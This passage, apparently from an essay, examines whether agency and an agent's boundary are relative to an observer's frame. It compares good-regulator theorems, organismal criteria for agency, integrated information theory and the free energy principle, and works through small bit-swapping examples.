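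Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that they take the machine as given. To obtain a candidate system from a universe with nothing outside it, one would first have to define an individual or a boundary. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) removes the reference to internal states and interprets only a system's outward behaviour, but someone still has to specify which events count as outward behaviour.

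In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) start with an agent, an environment and a *good set* of joint states that an observer regards as satisfactory. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty set of states that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to sensor input, although the beliefs may be trivial.

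In the three-unit example, the observer's choice of goal determines whether the agent is a good regulator and what it can be interpreted as believing. Let a be the agent and b its environment, and suppose one observer wants the two bits to match. If they match now, swapping them keeps them matched, so a is a good regulator, and the observer can interpret a = 0 as the belief that b is 0. A second observer wants the bits to differ. Swapping preserves that too, so a is again a good regulator, but this observer can interpret a = 0 as the belief that b is 1. A third observer wants a to be 0 and b to be 1. One swap reverses the values, so a is not a good regulator for this observer.

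Observers can therefore choose the goal, but the dynamics determine which goals the agent can meet. They could also call b the agent and a the environment without changing any of these results. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regulation is nearly symmetrical, and write that the norms and beliefs "belong to the observer as much as to the agent itself". They add that the choice is not arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system.

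### Agents that nobody has to choose

Realists think that some systems are agents whatever anyone chooses. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, defend the claim that a whole organism can be a cause in its own right. They want to rule out three rival views: that the environment does the causing, that some part of the organism does it, or that its smallest physical constituents do. They propose eight criteria:

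| Criterion | Potter and Mitchell's case for it |
|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A membrane or skin keeps an organism out of equilibrium with its surroundings and shelters it from outside forces |
| Persistence | An organism keeps rebuilding the same organisation while its atoms come and go |
| Endogenous activity | Organisms don't just wait for stimuli, and in brain scans activity for a specific task is only 1–2% of background activity |
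| Holistic integration | Parts work differently depending on the whole, as when a bacterium's metabolism alters how it steers towards food |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Quantum physics leaves more than one outcome open |
| Multiple realisability | Many detailed arrangements of incoming signals have the same effect on a neuron |
| Historicity | Evolution and learning explain why an organism responds to a signal as it does |
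| Agent-level normativity | Events are good or bad for the whole organism, because natural selection acts on its survival |

On this account, each criterion is necessary and a matter of degree, so different organisms have different "agency profiles". The first criterion takes the boundary to be a physical barrier, which doesn't help us draw the boundary for the person and the stick or for a scattered ant colony.

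The last two criteria offer a better answer. When single cells evolved into multicellular bodies, natural selection stopped favouring the survival of each cell and began favouring the survival of the body. On this view, the body is the agent because of that history, and an observer who drew the boundary around one liver cell would be wrong. This is probably the strongest reply to the relativist. But the visitors to the exoplanet would have to reconstruct the history before they could use it, and the reply doesn't apply to a system that has neither evolved nor learned.

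Multiple realisability also gives a reason to prefer one grain over another, because the receiving neuron itself is insensitive to certain details. The requirement of indeterminacy is harder to defend, because an effect can depend on a broad pattern and not on its details in a deterministic world too. Taken literally, the requirement would rule out agents in any deterministic simulation.

Albantakis and colleagues go further and hold that a system's causal borders are intrinsic, in that they depend only on how its units constrain one another. Baltieri and colleagues contrast integrated information theory with the free energy principle, which allows several partitions at different scales to count as systems at once. They see this as an advantage because a society, a person and a cell could then all be agents. Under integrated information theory, the observer does not have to choose a partition,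 but the borders are intrinsic only once someone has chosen the units, as the switch and lamp example showed.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) takes a realist view of agency but doesn't treat the statistics as basic. It grounds agency in how an organism's processes sustain one another, together with measurement and control, and treats Markov blankets as a way of redescribing that organisation. If this is right, we shouldn't expect a blanket to identify an agent without some knowledge of the organisation it redescribes.

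*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* raises a different objection, that predicting behaviour is not the same as finding the mechanism behind it. Assuming that a chess program wants to win may let us predict its next move, but it does not explain how the program selects one. The paper also objects that models like Virgo and colleagues' cannot distinguish the agent from its environment, which is true of a and b. The first objection holds against anyone who offers an as-if description as an explanation. Virgo and colleagues do not, since they derive their models from dynamics they already know.

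The paper's own proposal has two levels, each with its own law. The lower level contains the agent's body and its surroundings. The upper level holds a list of equations, and feedback control adjusts the lower level to satisfy them. A separate law changes the list, and the paper identifies this law with the "I" that starts an action. The boundary of the agent's own dynamics therefore lies between the two levels, not around the body.

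But the upper law is independent only because the modeller leaves the list out of the lower level. A physical system must store the list somewhere. If the modeller counts that storage as part of the lower level, one law covers everything, and by the paper's test the upper level seems to have no causal power. Deciding what belongs to each level therefore raises the same problem as choosing a partition.

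### The comparison with velocity

The phrase "reference frame" suggests that agency might be relative in the way velocity is, which would not be a problem. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h on a train moving at 100 km/h, the passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the platform. Anyone who knows the first figure and the train's speed can calculate the second without observing the passenger again. (Near the speed of light, the formula still exists but is more complicated.) Whether agency is relative in this way depends on whether a similar rule converts agency scores from one reference frame to another.

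Abel and colleagues' mirror result gives a rule for swapping the labels "agent" and "environment". The agent's plasticity becomes its empowerment and vice versa, just as a train's velocity relative to the platform is the reverse of the platform's velocity relative to the train. When a system takes in more variables, there is only a one-sided rule, that self-prediction cannot fall.

Two small worlds show that no general formula can give a system's new scores from its old scores and the change of boundary alone. In the three-unit example, where a and b swap values, {a} has a self-prediction of 0 bits and an environmental dependence of 1. It has the same scores in the ring, where a copies b, b copies c and c copies a. Adding b to the system changes the scores to 2 and 0 in the first world, but to 1 and 1 in the ring. A modeller therefore has to compute the new scores from the rules of each world.

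The scores depend on the modeller's choices, but that doesn't make them arbitrary. A quantity is *relative* if it has a definite value once someone specifies the frame, and there may still be good reasons to prefer one frame to another. The rules, the starting distribution and the partition together fix the scores, so two modellers who state their partitions have no reason to disagree about them. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* conflates relativity with arbitrariness when it defines relativity as dependence on arbitrary commitments.

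*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent in a way that depends on choices such as what counts as "outside", which coarse labels count as objects and how far ahead the modeller looks. The paper denies that this is an "arbitrary observer effect", because the choices are part of specifying the theory, and it compares systems only under matching choices.

Comparing two systems is meaningful when the observer makes the same choices for both, but a different shared choice can reverse the result. Suppose a and b swap values perfectly at each step, while c keeps its value but has a one-in-ten chance of flipping. The current value of c gives 0.53 bits of information about its value one step ahead, while the current value of a gives none about its own. Two steps ahead, the figures are 0.32 bits for c and 1 bit for a. Comparisons of velocity don't reverse in this way. If one train is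 catching up with another as seen from the platform, it is also catching up as seen from any other train.

The choice of frame also has more influence over agency than over velocity. A frame in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* includes a decision about which goals and which changes count, whereas choosing to measure velocity from the platform does not involve deciding what counts as moving. Someone who wants a particular verdict about agency can therefore often choose a frame that produces it. A relativist who wants to avoid this has to limit which frames are admissible.

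### Which frames should count?

One limit on the observer's choices is that a verdict about agency should hold up when someone intervenes on the system. If someone warms the room, a working thermostat turns the heating off, while the broken one keeps outputting 20°. This shows that the broken thermostat isn't regulating the room. It doesn't settle whether the agent is the working thermostat alone or the thermostat with its heater, because both respond. The observer also has to choose the interventions, such as whether to test the soap bubble with a draught or a pin.

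Predictive gain is also hard to compare across partitions, because a larger system has more behaviour to predict. Orseau and colleagues did not face this problem because they compared two descriptions of the same triangle. A fair comparison of partitions would score predictions of the whole world, using an agent description for the system and a device description for everything else, so that leaving out the difficult parts could not improve a score. The result would still depend on which descriptions were allowed, and the example of the triangle that changed goals shows how much that can matter.

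Simplicity could break ties between frames that predict equally well. But a frame's description length depends on the programming language, so when two frames differ by only a few bits, the choice of language can decide which is simpler. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* mentions preferring simple goals as one way to rule out silly ones, and cites Armstrong and Mindermann's 2018 paper, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

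Limiting the frames does bring back the problem of selection, since a rule for choosing frames is also a rule for choosing boundaries. The problem is milder, though, because none of these limits specifies the agent in advance and each applies equally to every candidate. If they all gave roughly the same boundary for a bacterium, the modeller's choice among them would matter little. They may never give the same boundary for the person with the stick, and in that case it makes sense for the modeller to state which boundary they mean.
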